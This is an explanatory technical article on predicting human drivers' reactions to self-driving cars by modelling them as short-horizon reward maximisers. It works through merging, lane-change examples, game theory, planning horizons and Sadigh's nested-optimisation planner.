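# Predicting how people react to a robot by modelling them as short-horizon reward maximisers

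## Why a robot needs a model of how people react

A robot that moves among people, such as a self-driving car or an arm that hands parts to a worker, has to predict what those people will do before it can choose its own movements. One widely used method treats the person as a short-horizon reward maximiser, someone who looks a few seconds ahead, anticipates what the robot will do in that time, and picks the actions that are best for them. Much of the founding work appeared from 2016 onwards and concerned self-driving cars. It borrows from game theory, control engineering and psychological research on how people make decisions.

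### Merging into dense traffic

*Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (Bouton, Nakhaei and colleagues, 2019) simulates a car on a ramp that must join a main road, where the other cars have priority. Those cars are 4 metres long and move at about 5 metres per second, and the gaps between them can be shorter than 2 metres. When the gaps are that short, the merging car can get in only if a car on the main road slows down for it.

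A planner that treats other drivers as moving obstacles cannot count on them to make room. It forecasts a path for each car, often by assuming that the car will hold its present speed, and then looks for a route that avoids all those paths. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* (Sadigh, 2020) describes this as the common assumption in the self-driving industry. Suppose every gap on the main road is 2 metres. If the planner assumes that all the cars will hold their speed, it forecasts that the gaps will stay at 2 metres. Every route onto the main road then ends in a forecast collision, so the car stays on the ramp until the whole queue has passed. But Sadigh points out that drivers tend to slow down when a car starts nudging into their lane. If a driver slows from 5 to 4 metres per second while the car ahead stays at 5, the gap between them grows by a metre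 every second. After four seconds it is 6 metres, enough for the merging car with a metre to spare at each end.

Roboticists call the deadlock on the ramp the freezing robot problem, and it occurs in pedestrian crowds as well as on roads. Part of the cause is uncertainty. A cautious robot rules out every spot that a person might reach, and in a crowd those spots soon cover all the free ground. Better forecasts would shrink the area ruled out. But *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) repeats an older argument that a robot with the exact path of every pedestrian could still freeze if its planner contained no model of how people and robot make room for each other. *Driving in Dense Traffic with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019) makes the same point about cars. The forecast leaves out the robot's own influence. While the car waits on the ramp, the drivers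 on the main road hold their speed as forecast, so the car keeps waiting and never collects evidence that moving over would have changed what they did. *Move Beyond Trajectories* (2021) therefore adopts a condition from earlier work on crowds, that a robot must couple its predictions of people to its own planning to avoid freezing.

Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, built the founding version of the short-horizon model on the observation that a car's actions change what other drivers do. They argue that planning to stay out of everyone's way ignores this effect and makes a car defensive and hard for others to read. Their poster for the paper compares a car that treats the human driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind them with one that merges ahead because it predicts that the driver will brake. In the longer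 journal version, *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues (2018) grant that the moving-obstacle approach is physically safe, but object to what the car gives up for that safety.

Planners that assume every other car will keep a constant speed are still in use, partly because they do well on ordinary roads. In *Driving is a Game*, Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one in simulated traffic whose cars followed a model learned from driving data. It scored 88.5 out of 100 on a broad set of driving scenes but only 63.4 on thirty hand-built lane changes in light to heavy traffic. The researchers then ranked candidate manoeuvres from the same generator with a method in which the cars react to each other. The lane-change score rose to 70.0, while the broad score fell slightly to 87.4. In traffic with simpler, rule-following cars, a variant of their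 method beat the constant-speed planner on lane changes by less than half a point. The size of the benefit therefore depends heavily on how the simulated drivers respond, and no human drove in either test.

Relying on other people to give way is also risky. *Interaction-Aware Trajectory Prediction and Planning for Autonomous Vehicles in Forced Merge Scenarios* (2021) describes how drivers who notice a merging car may yield or carry on, depending on their intentions. A car that assumes everyone will yield will eventually cut in front of a driver who won't. It needs to predict a particular driver's response to a particular manoeuvre accurately enough to tell whether the merge will work.

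### States, plans and horizons

The ramp illustrates the terms engineers use for planning. The *state* describes the situation at one moment. For each vehicle, Bouton and colleagues record the distance to the merge point, speed and acceleration. For each human driver, they add a number between 0 and 1 for how willing the driver is to yield, which the merging car cannot observe directly. An *action* is what an agent does in one time step. Their merging car can take seven actions: leave its acceleration unchanged, raise or lower it by a half or a whole metre per second squared, brake hard, or release the brake.

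A *reward function* scores how good each moment is for one agent, given what both agents do. In this simulation the merging car loses 1 for a collision and gains 1 for reaching a point 50 metres past the merge. A reward that comes one step later counts for 95 per cent as much, which favours merging sooner. But when Bouton and colleagues trained a car from the start in dense traffic, it learned to stay on the ramp indefinitely, avoiding every collision but never merging. They solved this by training first in lighter traffic, where a learning car is more likely to complete a merge by chance.

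Their car learned a *policy*, a rule that gives an action for every situation and can therefore respond to what the other drivers do. A *plan* is a fixed sequence of future actions, such as accelerating for a second, moving over and then straightening up. The difference matters a lot when a robot interacts with people, because someone who expects it to follow a fixed plan will not expect it to back off.

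The *planning horizon* is how far ahead an agent adds up reward when choosing an action, counted in steps (N) or in seconds. On the ramp, a planner with a one-second horizon predicts that the gap will grow from 2 metres to 3 and finds no way in, even if it predicts the other driver's reaction perfectly. With a four-second horizon, it finds a way to merge. But longer horizons take more computation, and forecasts get worse further ahead. The usual compromise is *receding-horizon planning*, in which the agent plans N steps ahead, carries out the first step, and then plans N steps again from the new situation.

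*Cooperation-Aware Lane Change Maneuver in Dense Traffic based on Model Predictive Control* (Bae, Saxena and colleagues, 2019) gives a worked example for a car that will get stuck at the end of its lane unless another driver lets it in. At each step, the controller generates random sequences of steering and acceleration. A neural network predicts how the surrounding cars would respond to each sequence, and the controller rejects any that would bring the cars too close together. It scores the rest by how near they bring the car to the target lane and the desired speed, with penalties for harsh or jerky control. It applies only the first input of the best sequence, then checks where the other cars have actually gone and plans again. Bae and colleagues acknowledge that their network predicts the most probable reactions and that real drivers may do something else. Replanning protects the car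 from bad predictions to some extent, because it can correct for them one step later instead of at the end of the manoeuvre. They also advise a planning horizon long enough to cover the other drivers' reaction time, since a reaction beyond the horizon cannot influence the choice.

### The merge as a two-player game

Once the car's best action depends on the driver's and the driver's on the car's, the problem has the form of a game. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, writes it down for a robot R and a human H. The state $x$ covers the world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action $u_R$, the person takes an action $u_H$, and each side collects its own reward:

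$$r_R(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad r_H(x, u_R, u_H; \theta_H).$$

Both actions appear in both functions. A driver's comfort depends on where the robot car goes, and the robot's progress depends on whether the driver brakes. The parameters $\theta$ describe what each side cares about, for instance how much a driver minds a delay compared with a tight gap, and neither side necessarily knows the other's. Over an encounter that lasts until step $T$, the person's total is

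$$R_H(x^0, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H; \theta_H) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} r_H(x^t, u_R^t, u_H^t; \theta_H),$$

where $x^0$ is the starting state and the bold letters stand for whole sequences of actions. The robot's total has the same form. Here $T$ is the length of the entire encounter, and either side's planning horizon may be a good deal shorter.

A one-step version of the merge, with invented rewards, is enough to show the main ideas of game theory. The robot car either moves over or waits, and the driver either slows down or keeps going at the same speed.

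| | Driver slows down | Driver keeps speed |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves over** | car 2, driver 1 | car −10, driver −10 |
| **Car waits** | car 0, driver 1 | car 0, driver 2 |

An agent's *best response* is the choice that gives it the highest reward when the other agent's behaviour is fixed. If the car moves over, the driver's best response is to slow down, which gives a reward of 1 rather than −10. If the car waits, the driver's best response is to keep speed.

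A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices where neither side can gain by changing only its own choice. This game has two equilibria in which neither side chooses at random. In one, the car moves over and the driver slows down. In the other, the car waits and the driver keeps speed.

In a *leader–follower game*, also called a Stackelberg game, one side commits first and the other gives its best response. The outcome depends on who leads. If the car leads, it moves over because it can predict that the driver will then slow down. If the driver leads, by visibly holding speed, the car waits.

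### Three reasons not to solve the full game

Dragan gives three reasons not to predict the driver by solving this game in full for the whole encounter and using the driver's half of the solution.

The full game is computationally intractable. If each side can choose among the seven actions of Bouton and colleagues' car at each of eight steps, it has 7⁸ possible plans, nearly 5.8 million, and the two sides' plans can be paired in about 33 trillion ways. The real problem is even larger. Solving a game that unfolds over time means finding a pair of policies, and there are far more policies than plans. Real steering and braking also vary continuously, and each side has to allow for its uncertainty about what the other wants. Distelzweig and colleagues still called a direct solution intractable in 2025. They approximate one by giving each car a short list of candidate paths, 128 for the robot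 car and five for each of the others. Over ten rounds, the cars take turns re-weighting their own lists in response to the others' lists.

Another problem is that the game can have several equilibria, and a robot that had computed them all would still not know which one the person was using. Dragan writes that there will be many when the two sides have different rewards. As a general rule this is too strong, since some games between parties with opposed interests have a single equilibrium, and parties with identical interests can face several. For example, two people who meet in a corridor both want to get past, and it works equally well if both keep left or both keep right. For merging, however, the worry is justified. In the table, if the car acts on the equilibrium in which the driver slows down, while the driver acts on the one in which the car waits, the car moves over, the driver keeps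 speed, and they collide.

Dragan's third reason is that, even with unlimited computing power and a single equilibrium, the solution would be a poor model of how people decide in day-to-day tasks. She cites Hedden and Zhang's 2002 experiments on strategic reasoning in matrix games, which are laid out like the table above, and Ariel Rubinstein's 1998 book on bounded rationality. Neither is a study of traffic, and experienced drivers might arrive at something close to an equilibrium through habit, without calculating anything. Unlike her other two reasons, this one can be settled only by evidence about human behaviour. Some engineers still use equilibrium models. *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving* (2025), a survey, includes a framework for merging that models the vehicles' interaction with a Nash equilibrium.

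Sadigh and colleagues gave the person a much easier problem than the full game by having the robot lead and the person follow. The person looks a short way ahead, takes the robot's behaviour over that stretch as given, and does what is best for themselves. Because the person no longer tries to influence the robot, there is no loop in which each side reasons about the other's reasoning. There is also usually only one best response to a known course of action, whereas the full game has several solutions. The short horizon keeps the remaining calculation small. In the merging example, the driver on the main road sees the car coming over and brakes, without considering whether holding speed might make it move back onto the ramp.

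## What it means to maximise reward over a short horizon

In the short-horizon model, the driver who brakes for a merging car has made a plan a few steps long, and will make another a moment later. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, gives a formula for that plan. In the notation of the merging game, counting from the present step $t$, it is

$$\mathbf{u}_H^* = \arg\max_{u_H^{t},\,\dots,\,u_H^{t+N-1}} \; \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_H\left(x^{t+k},\, \tilde{u}_R^{t+k},\, u_H^{t+k}\right).$$

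$N$ is the number of steps in the person's planning horizon, and $k$ numbers those steps from 0, the present, to $N-1$, the last step that affects the choice. The state $x^{t+k}$ is the situation $k$ steps from now. The person sees the present state and works out each later state from the one before, using a rule for how the person's and robot's actions change the state. For a car, the rule describes how steering and acceleration change its position, heading and speed.

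The tilde in $\tilde{u}_R$ marks the robot's action as the person predicts it, which may differ from what the robot actually does. How the person arrives at this prediction is a separate assumption. The definition requires only that they have a predicted robot plan and treat it as fixed while choosing their own actions.

The reward function $r_H$ gives the person's reward at each step. Sadigh's version for drivers adds up weighted terms for keeping away from the edges of the road, staying near the middle of a lane, driving close to the speed limit, pointing along the road and avoiding the robot car. The weights are the $\theta_H$ from the merging game, left out of the formula for brevity. The arg max is the sequence of actions $u_H$ with the highest total reward, and the star marks that sequence.

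The person weights rewards equally over the next $N$ steps and ignores any that come later. They plan with a receding horizon, taking only the first action of the sequence with the highest total reward. At the next step they choose a new sequence of $N$ actions, and by then they may expect the robot to do something different.

### A driver behind a slow truck

Suppose a driver is stuck behind a slow self-driving truck and expects it to hold its speed. Staying behind gives the driver a reward of 0 per step. Changing lanes gives −3 in the first step, for the risk and effort of pulling out, then −1 while the car settles into the new lane, and +1 in every later step for the faster journey. The total reward for changing lanes depends on how many steps the driver adds up.

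| Horizon $N$ | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward in the last step counted | −3 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Total for changing lanes | −3 | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |

A driver with $N = 5$ compares −1 with 0 and stays. A driver with $N = 7$ compares +1 with 0 and pulls out. At $N = 6$ the options tie, so the model cannot make a prediction without a tie-breaking rule. The road, the truck and the driver's tastes are the same in all three cases. A robot that has the right reward function but takes $N$ to be 7 when it is really 5 will wrongly predict that the driver pulls out.

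The formula also allows plans such as waiting two steps and then changing. They don't help here, because waiting leaves fewer steps in which to earn back the initial 4 points.

The driver with $N = 5$ never pulls out, even though they reconsider at every step. After one step behind the truck, the situation is the same as before, so the driver again adds up −3, −1, +1, +1 and +1, gets −1, and stays. The window moves forward with the driver, so the steps that would make the change worthwhile always lie just beyond it. Replanning helps when a forecast turns out wrong, and this driver's forecast was correct. Over 100 steps the driver passes up 94 points.

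A change in the situation can change the driver's choice, and the robot can cause such a change. If the truck slows a little, so that each step behind it gives a reward of −0.3, five steps add up to −1.5. Changing lanes, at −1, is now better, so the driver pulls out.

A short horizon makes the driver passive in this example, but in other situations it makes a driver reckless. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated a driver who wants to move into a lane where two other cars are travelling at two-thirds of the driver's preferred speed. They tried horizons of 3, 5 and 7 steps, and four weights on keeping to the preferred speed. With a horizon of 7, the driver merged between the two cars at every weight. With a horizon of 3 or 5, the driver went off the road to overtake the car in front when the weight on speed was high enough. The test involved no human drivers,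 so it shows how sensitive the model is to $N$ but not which $N$ suits real drivers.

### Steps and seconds

The time covered by a horizon of $N$ steps depends on how long each step lasts. The drivers in that simulation chose a new action every tenth of a second, so $N = 5$ covered half a second, and horizons of 5 and 7 steps differed by a fifth of a second. If each step lasted one second, $N = 5$ would cover five seconds.

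Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, use both scales in one system for a self-driving car. A detailed planner looks 5 steps of 0.1 seconds ahead, and a coarser one looks 10 steps of 0.5 seconds ahead. At their highway speed of 30 metres per second, the detailed planner covers 15 metres of road and the coarse one covers 150. They also treat 1.5 seconds as typical for a lane change, so a driver with a half-second horizon would count only the first third of the manoeuvre, which includes most of the trouble of changing lanes and little of the benefit.

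Rewards have to scale with the step length too. If an engineer divides each one-second step in the truck example into ten, each new step should carry a tenth of the reward. The driver then still breaks even after six seconds, which is now 60 steps. But if the engineer leaves $N$ at 5, the driver's foresight drops from five seconds to half a second, perhaps unintentionally.

The person's horizon can also differ from the robot's. Sadigh uses one $N$ for both. *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* (2025) gives the person a separate horizon, $N_H$, and compares a robot that sets $N_H$ to zero with one that sets it equal to its own horizon.

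### Greed, impatience, deadlines, noise and mistakes

Several other assumptions about people can also lead to the prediction that the driver stays behind the truck, but their predictions differ once the situation changes.

One-step greed is the extreme case, $N = 1$. The driver counts only the −3 and stays. A driver with $N = 5$ also stays. If the truck moves aside, changing lanes becomes easier and gives −1 in the first step and +1 in every later step. The greedy driver still stays because the first step is a loss, but the driver with $N = 5$ changes lanes because the total is +3. Dragan describes a robot that hands objects to people and assumes they will take the object in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if placing it afterwards will be awkward. She calls such people "greedy" or "myopic", though the literature also uses *myopic* for horizons of several steps.

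Impatience is usually modelled by discounting, in which a reward loses value the later it comes. The driver multiplies the reward $k$ steps ahead by $\gamma^k$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With no limit on the horizon, the total for changing lanes is

$$-3 - \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots \;=\; -3 - \gamma + \frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma},$$

which is positive once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.82. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the total is +4.2 and the driver changes lanes. At $\gamma = 0.8$ it is −0.6 and the driver stays, just like the driver with $N = 5$.

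The two drivers can choose differently when a large reward lies far ahead. Suppose a solid line is about to rule out any later lane change, and the faster lane leads to an exit worth +100 at the twentieth step. To the driver with $\gamma = 0.8$, those 100 points are worth about 1.4 now, enough to turn −0.6 into a gain. The driver with $N = 5$ ignores the exit, whatever its value, because it lies beyond the five-step horizon.

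Researchers often treat discounting and a short horizon as interchangeable. To simulate myopic people, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) lowers their discount factor. In *Inferring Foresightedness in Dynamic Noncooperative Games* (2024), Armstrong, Park and colleagues also discount future costs, and say that an agent's actions don't depend on costs beyond an "effective time horizon". That is a fair approximation when later costs are of ordinary size, but a discounted cost never reaches zero, so a large enough one still matters. Chan and colleagues define the two separately, as a low discount factor and as a number of steps after which nothing matters. A person can have both limits at once. With $\gamma = 0.9$, changing lanes is worthwhile for the driver behind the truck only if their horizon is at least 9 steps, compared with 7 without discounting.

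Patient people can also behave as if they discount future rewards, because they can't foresee them well. In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) analyse people who are perfectly patient but can only simulate the future with random error. If they are sensible, they shift their estimates towards what they would have guessed beforehand, which has the same effect as discounting. Suppose the driver is patient but unsure how fast the other lane will move, and so counts each later gain as half a point. It then takes eight such steps to recover the initial loss instead of four.

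A driver with unlimited foresight would also stay behind the truck if they were leaving the road in five steps, because they would lose a point overall by changing lanes. In the notation of the merging game, the encounter's length $T$ is short in that case, whereas the short-horizon model makes $N$ short whatever $T$ is. The farsighted driver's choice depends on how close the exit is, so they would change lanes seven steps before it but not five. The driver with $N = 5$ stays behind the truck whether there are five steps of road left or five hundred.

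*Multimodal Probabilistic Model-Based Planning for Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) uses all three quantities in the rule by which a robot car chooses its actions. The car adds up expected costs over $N$ steps, discounts each by a power of $\gamma$, and counts no costs after the interaction ends. In practice $N$ is 15, and each step lasts a tenth of a second. Letting $N$ grow without limit removes the horizon but keeps the discounting.

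Noise is a different kind of limit. A *noisily rational* person chooses better options more often, but not always. The probability of choosing a plan is proportional to $e^{\beta R}$, where $R$ is the plan's total reward and $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the better one. At $\beta = 0$ the choice is random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches the strict maximum. If the driver weighs only staying against changing now, and $\beta = 1$, then

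$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{e^{R}}{1 + e^{R}},$$

where $R$ is the total for changing lanes. This gives 27 per cent at $N = 5$, 50 per cent at $N = 6$ and 73 per cent at $N = 7$. The horizon still decides which option is more likely, and the noise decides how often the driver takes the other one.

Noise also changes what happens when the driver keeps replanning. Without it, the driver with $N = 5$ stays behind the truck for ever. If noise gives the same driver a 27 per cent chance of pulling out at each step, the chance of pulling out within five steps is about 79 per cent. A small error in the prediction for one step can therefore grow into a large error over a whole encounter.

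Random noise can't replace a short horizon, however, because a short horizon produces errors in the same direction. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* criticises the standard practice of adding random error to optimal decisions, and instead simulates the limited computation itself. In the truck example, changing lanes is worth +94 to a driver who counts 100 steps. Lowering $\beta$ brings that driver's choices closer to 50/50, but no positive value of $\beta$ makes staying more likely than changing lanes.

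A driver may also stay because of a false belief. If they think the truck will turn off after three steps and leave the road clear, they expect staying to earn 0 for three steps and +1 per step after that. Changing lanes would then seem at least 3 points worse, however far ahead they looked. If the truck drives straight on, a driver who learns from this will drop the belief and change lanes. The driver with $N = 5$ already expected the truck to carry on, so seeing it do so would not change their choice. Chan and colleagues model false beliefs by altering the probabilities with which a person thinks one state follows another. In one version, people overestimate their control over chance events, and in another, they overestimate the chance of a good outcome. Both kinds of people can choose badly even when they look many steps ahead.

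These cases are easy to separate in an example that states the rewards and beliefs, but a short horizon is much harder to tell from an unusual reward function when a robot can observe only the person's behaviour.

### What lies beyond the horizon

So far the driver has treated everything past the last step as worth nothing. A *terminal value* replaces that zero with an estimate of how good the future beyond the horizon will be. The person now maximises

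$$\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} r_H\left(x^{t+k},\, \tilde{u}_R^{t+k},\, u_H^{t+k}\right) + V_H\left(x^{t+N}\right),$$

where $V_H$ gives a value to the state that the plan ends in. Take a driver with a horizon of only two steps, who knows from experience that being in the faster lane is worth about +5, while being behind the truck is worth 0. Changing lanes now totals −3 − 1 + 5 = +1, and the driver pulls out. Without the terminal value, the same two steps gave −4.

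The total matches the one for $N = 7$ because five more steps in the faster lane would bring +5. The estimate lets the driver account for those steps without imagining each one. With good enough estimates, even a single step of lookahead would be enough. Being halfway through the lane change is worth −1 + 5 = +4, so the total is again −3 + 4 = +1. But if the driver learned to drive in rush hour and values the faster lane at only +3, the total is −1 and they stay in their lane.

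Chess players and chess programs cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, so they look a limited number of moves ahead and judge the positions they could reach. *Finite Planning Horizons* (Woodford, 2020) describes how a program estimates the chance of winning from each of these positions and works back to the best first move. An earlier talk with the same title (Woodford, 2018) applies the idea to household spending. The household plans $k$ periods ahead, discounts later periods and puts a value on the savings or debts it will have at the end of the plan. In *Monetary Policy Analysis when Planning Horizons are Finite*, people learn such values from experience. A household that plans a year ahead can therefore still save for old age, provided it has learned what savings are worth.

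A short horizon limits how far ahead a person works things out step by step. It implies indifference to the later future only if the terminal value is zero. A person can also plan far ahead and care little about the later future. For example, a driver with $\gamma = 0.5$ could trace the next hundred steps in detail and still stay behind the truck, because the gains from the third step onwards would add up to only half a point. The everyday sense of "horizon" does not clearly separate how far ahead people plan in detail from how far ahead they care. *Agent Design Space*, in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, illustrates the planning horizon with people who work hard now to get a holiday next year. They care about next year, but few of them have pictured every working day in between.

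Sadigh's formula has no terminal value, but some of its reward terms may partly serve as one. Most drivers want speed because it gets them somewhere sooner, so a reward for speed in the next half-second partly reflects the value of arriving sooner, even though the arrival is far outside that window.

Fisac and colleagues added a terminal value to the half-second planner of their self-driving car. They computed it in advance by solving a simplified five-second game between the car and a human driver, and they assumed that the human could estimate their own long-term value. In one simulated test, the car started behind a slower human-driven car with the goal of getting ahead. It sped up, then braked and stayed behind when it used the half-second planner alone, but with the terminal value added, it changed lanes, overtook and moved back in.

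The researchers then removed the terminal value and lengthened the planner's horizon to two seconds, but the car still stayed behind. They attributed this to the planner's assumption that the human knows the car's path several seconds ahead, whereas in the five-second game each side responds as events unfold. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from looking further ahead, because two seconds is well short of five and they could not compute a longer horizon.

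A two-step horizon with a good terminal value can give a robot the same predictions of a driver's actions as a seven-step horizon without one. The predictions differ when the road ahead is unusual. Suppose a sign warns that the faster lane closes after four steps, which would put the driver back behind the truck. A driver who looks seven steps ahead adds up −3, −1, +1, +1 and then zeros for a total of −2, and so stays behind the truck. A driver who looks two steps ahead and relies on the usual terminal value of +5 pulls out, unless experience has also taught them to assign a lower value to a lane with a closure sign.

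## How a robot plans with the predicted reaction

The short-horizon model gives the driver's best response to any robot plan. The robot can therefore run the model on each plan it is considering and choose the one with the highest reward, given the driver's predicted response.

### Planning around a best response

Sadigh and colleagues write this as one maximisation inside another. The inner one belongs to the driver. If the robot follows the plan $\mathbf{u}_R$ from the present state $x$, the driver's best response over the next $N$ steps is

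$$\mathbf{u}_H^*(x, \mathbf{u}_R) = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_H} R_H(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H).$$

This is the short-horizon model with one substitution: the robot's real plan replaces the driver's prediction of it. Sadigh justifies the substitution by the short horizon, over which she expects people to extrapolate the robot's course well enough. The outer maximisation is the robot's:

$$\mathbf{u}_R^* = \arg\max_{\mathbf{u}_R} R_R\big(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x, \mathbf{u}_R)\big).$$

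The robot's plan affects its reward directly, because the car makes progress or comes too close to something, and indirectly, through how the driver responds. A planner that treats the driver as a moving obstacle can use the same $R_R$, but with a fixed forecast of the driver's actions as the last argument.

Engineers call a machine underactuated when it has fewer motors than ways of moving. A cart with a pendulum hinged on top may have a motor for its wheels but none for the hinge, so its controller can swing the pendulum only by driving the cart. Sadigh treats a robot car and a human-driven car the same way. The robot controls its own steering and acceleration, and it can influence the other car only by changing which action is best for its driver. The comparison is imperfect because a pendulum follows a known equation of motion, whereas the robot has to solve the driver's planning problem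 to predict how the other car will move.

### A merge reduced to two numbers

An invented example small enough to solve by hand shows what the robot gains from the prediction and what it risks. The robot car moves $u_R$ metres across towards the driver's lane, and the driver shifts $u_H$ metres in the same direction to make room. The driver's reward is

$$R_H = -u_H^2 - 3(u_R - u_H)^2.$$

The first term is the driver's dislike of leaving the middle of the lane. The second is their dislike of being crowded, which grows with the part of the car's move that they have not matched. At the driver's best response, the derivative with respect to $u_H$ is zero:

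$$-2u_H + 6(u_R - u_H) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad u_H^* = 0.75\,u_R.$$

For every metre the car comes over, the driver gives up 75 centimetres. The robot's reward is

$$R_R = -(u_R - 2)^2 - 4(u_R - u_H)^2,$$

so it does best if it moves over by 2 metres without crowding the driver.

A robot that expects no reaction sets $u_H$ to zero and maximises $-(u_R-2)^2 - 4u_R^2$. It moves 0.4 metres and expects a reward of −3.20. The driver then shifts by 0.3 metres, so the actual reward is −2.60. A robot that uses the model replaces $u_H$ with $0.75\,u_R$ before maximising, which leaves $-(u_R-2)^2 - 0.25u_R^2$. It moves 1.6 metres, expecting the driver to shift by 1.2 metres and the reward to be −0.80.

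Now suppose the driver responds at only $0.25\,u_R$, as they would if their weight on crowding were a third instead of 3.

| Robot's reward | Driver responds at 0.75 | Driver responds at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| **Car moves 0.4 m** | −2.60 | −2.92 |
| **Car moves 1.6 m** | −0.80 | −5.92 |

The bold plan gains 1.80 with the responsive driver and loses 3.00 with the unresponsive one. If the robot had to choose between these two moves without knowing which driver it faced, the bold plan would be better on average only when more than 62.5 per cent of drivers were responsive.

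The cautious robot can also improve its reward by replanning. After the driver has shifted by 0.3 metres, the robot treats that as the driver's new fixed position, and its best move is now 0.64 metres. The driver shifts to 0.48, the robot moves to about 0.78, and so on. The robot approaches 1.0 metre and the driver 0.75, the Nash equilibrium of the game, where the robot's reward is −1.25. Without ever predicting a reaction, the robot gets three-quarters of the gain it would get by planning with the model. Replanning doesn't help a car waiting on a ramp, because its forecast rules out the first small move that would start the process.

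### Finding the plan by its gradient

Real plans are longer. With two controls, steering and acceleration, ten steps make 20 numbers for each car, and there is no formula for $\mathbf{u}_H^*$. Sadigh's planner starts from a candidate plan, works out which small changes would raise the robot's reward, makes them, and repeats. The direction of those changes is the gradient, which the chain rule splits into two parts:

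$$\frac{dR_R}{d\mathbf{u}_R} = \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial R_R}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The first term is the direct effect of changing the plan, and the second is the effect through the driver. Software can easily differentiate $R_R$. The slope of the driver's response, $\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*/\partial \mathbf{u}_R$, is harder to compute because $\mathbf{u}_H^*$ is the solution to an optimisation problem.

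Implicit differentiation supplies the slope without a formula for the response itself. At the driver's best response, no small change of action raises their reward, so

$$\frac{\partial R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H}\big(x, \mathbf{u}_R, \mathbf{u}_H^*(x, \mathbf{u}_R)\big) = 0.$$

This is true whatever the robot plans, so the left-hand side stays at zero as $\mathbf{u}_R$ changes. Differentiating it with respect to $\mathbf{u}_R$ gives

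$$\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\,\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} + \frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = 0,$$

and therefore

$$\frac{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^*}{\partial \mathbf{u}_R} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H^2}\right)^{-1}\frac{\partial^2 R_H}{\partial \mathbf{u}_H\,\partial \mathbf{u}_R}.$$

The matrix inside the brackets measures how sharply the driver's reward falls from its peak. The other matrix measures how much a change in the robot's plan tilts the driver's reward towards a different action. In the worked example they are −8 and 6, so the slope is $6/8 = 0.75$, as before. At $u_R = 1.6$ the direct part of the gradient is −2.4, because the car is already too close and would gain by backing off if the driver didn't move. The part due to the driver's reaction is +2.4, because each further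 centimetre makes the driver shift too. The two parts cancel, so the plan stops there.

The derivation requires $R_H$ to have continuous second derivatives near the best response. The best response must also be a peak in the interior of the driver's possible actions, where the matrix of second derivatives is negative definite and therefore invertible. A driver who is already braking as hard as the car allows violates this condition, since their reward might still be rising at the limit. Sadigh assumes a smooth reward and an unconstrained driver. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses the same derivative to train a generator of robot actions, and handles limits by differentiating only through the actions that are not at their limits. This works as long as a small change in the input leaves the same actions at their limits. *From Data to Rewards*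 (2025) uses the derivative to learn reward functions and assumes that the inner optimisation has converged to a local optimum. If the solver stops early, the first derivative of the inner objective is not yet zero, so the computed slope is wrong.

Even a correct slope describes only small changes. A driver on the main road may have two good replies to a merging car, speeding up to close the gap or braking to open it. Speeding up may be better while the merging car is barely over the line, and braking may be better once it is well over. Somewhere in between, the best response jumps from one to the other, and the jump can't be predicted from the slope just before it. Sadigh's planner searches locally using L-BFGS, an algorithm that estimates the curvature of the robot's reward from past gradients. It can therefore settle on a plan in which the robot hangs back, even when a much bolder plan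 would score higher.

The whole procedure is a loop within a loop:

1. The robot measures the position, heading and speed of both cars.
2. It takes a candidate plan for the next $N$ steps.
3. It solves the driver's problem for that plan, which gives the predicted response.
4. It computes its own reward and the gradient, including the part that runs through the driver.
5. It adjusts the plan and goes back to step 3, until no small adjustment helps.
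6. It carries out the first action of the plan, sees what the driver has really done, and starts again from step 1.

The robot solves the driver's problem again each time it adjusts its plan, so it may solve it many times before taking a single action. Sadigh describes this planning as close to real time.

### Manoeuvres in simulation

Sadigh first tried the planner on a simulated driver who followed the model exactly, with a reward function learned from one real person's driving. These runs show what the robot does when its predictions are right. In the control condition, the robot's reward resembled the driver's and favoured speed and avoiding collisions. In the experimental conditions, Sadigh added a term to the robot's reward for something the driver does.

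One added term penalised the square of the driver's speed. The two cars started in separate lanes, and the control robot did not interfere with the driver. The robot with the extra term moved in front of the driver, because the model predicted that the driver would brake. Another term rewarded the driver's sideways position, to the left in some runs and to the right in others. In these runs the robot started ahead of the driver in the same lane and straddled two lanes, so that the driver's best response was to take the free one.

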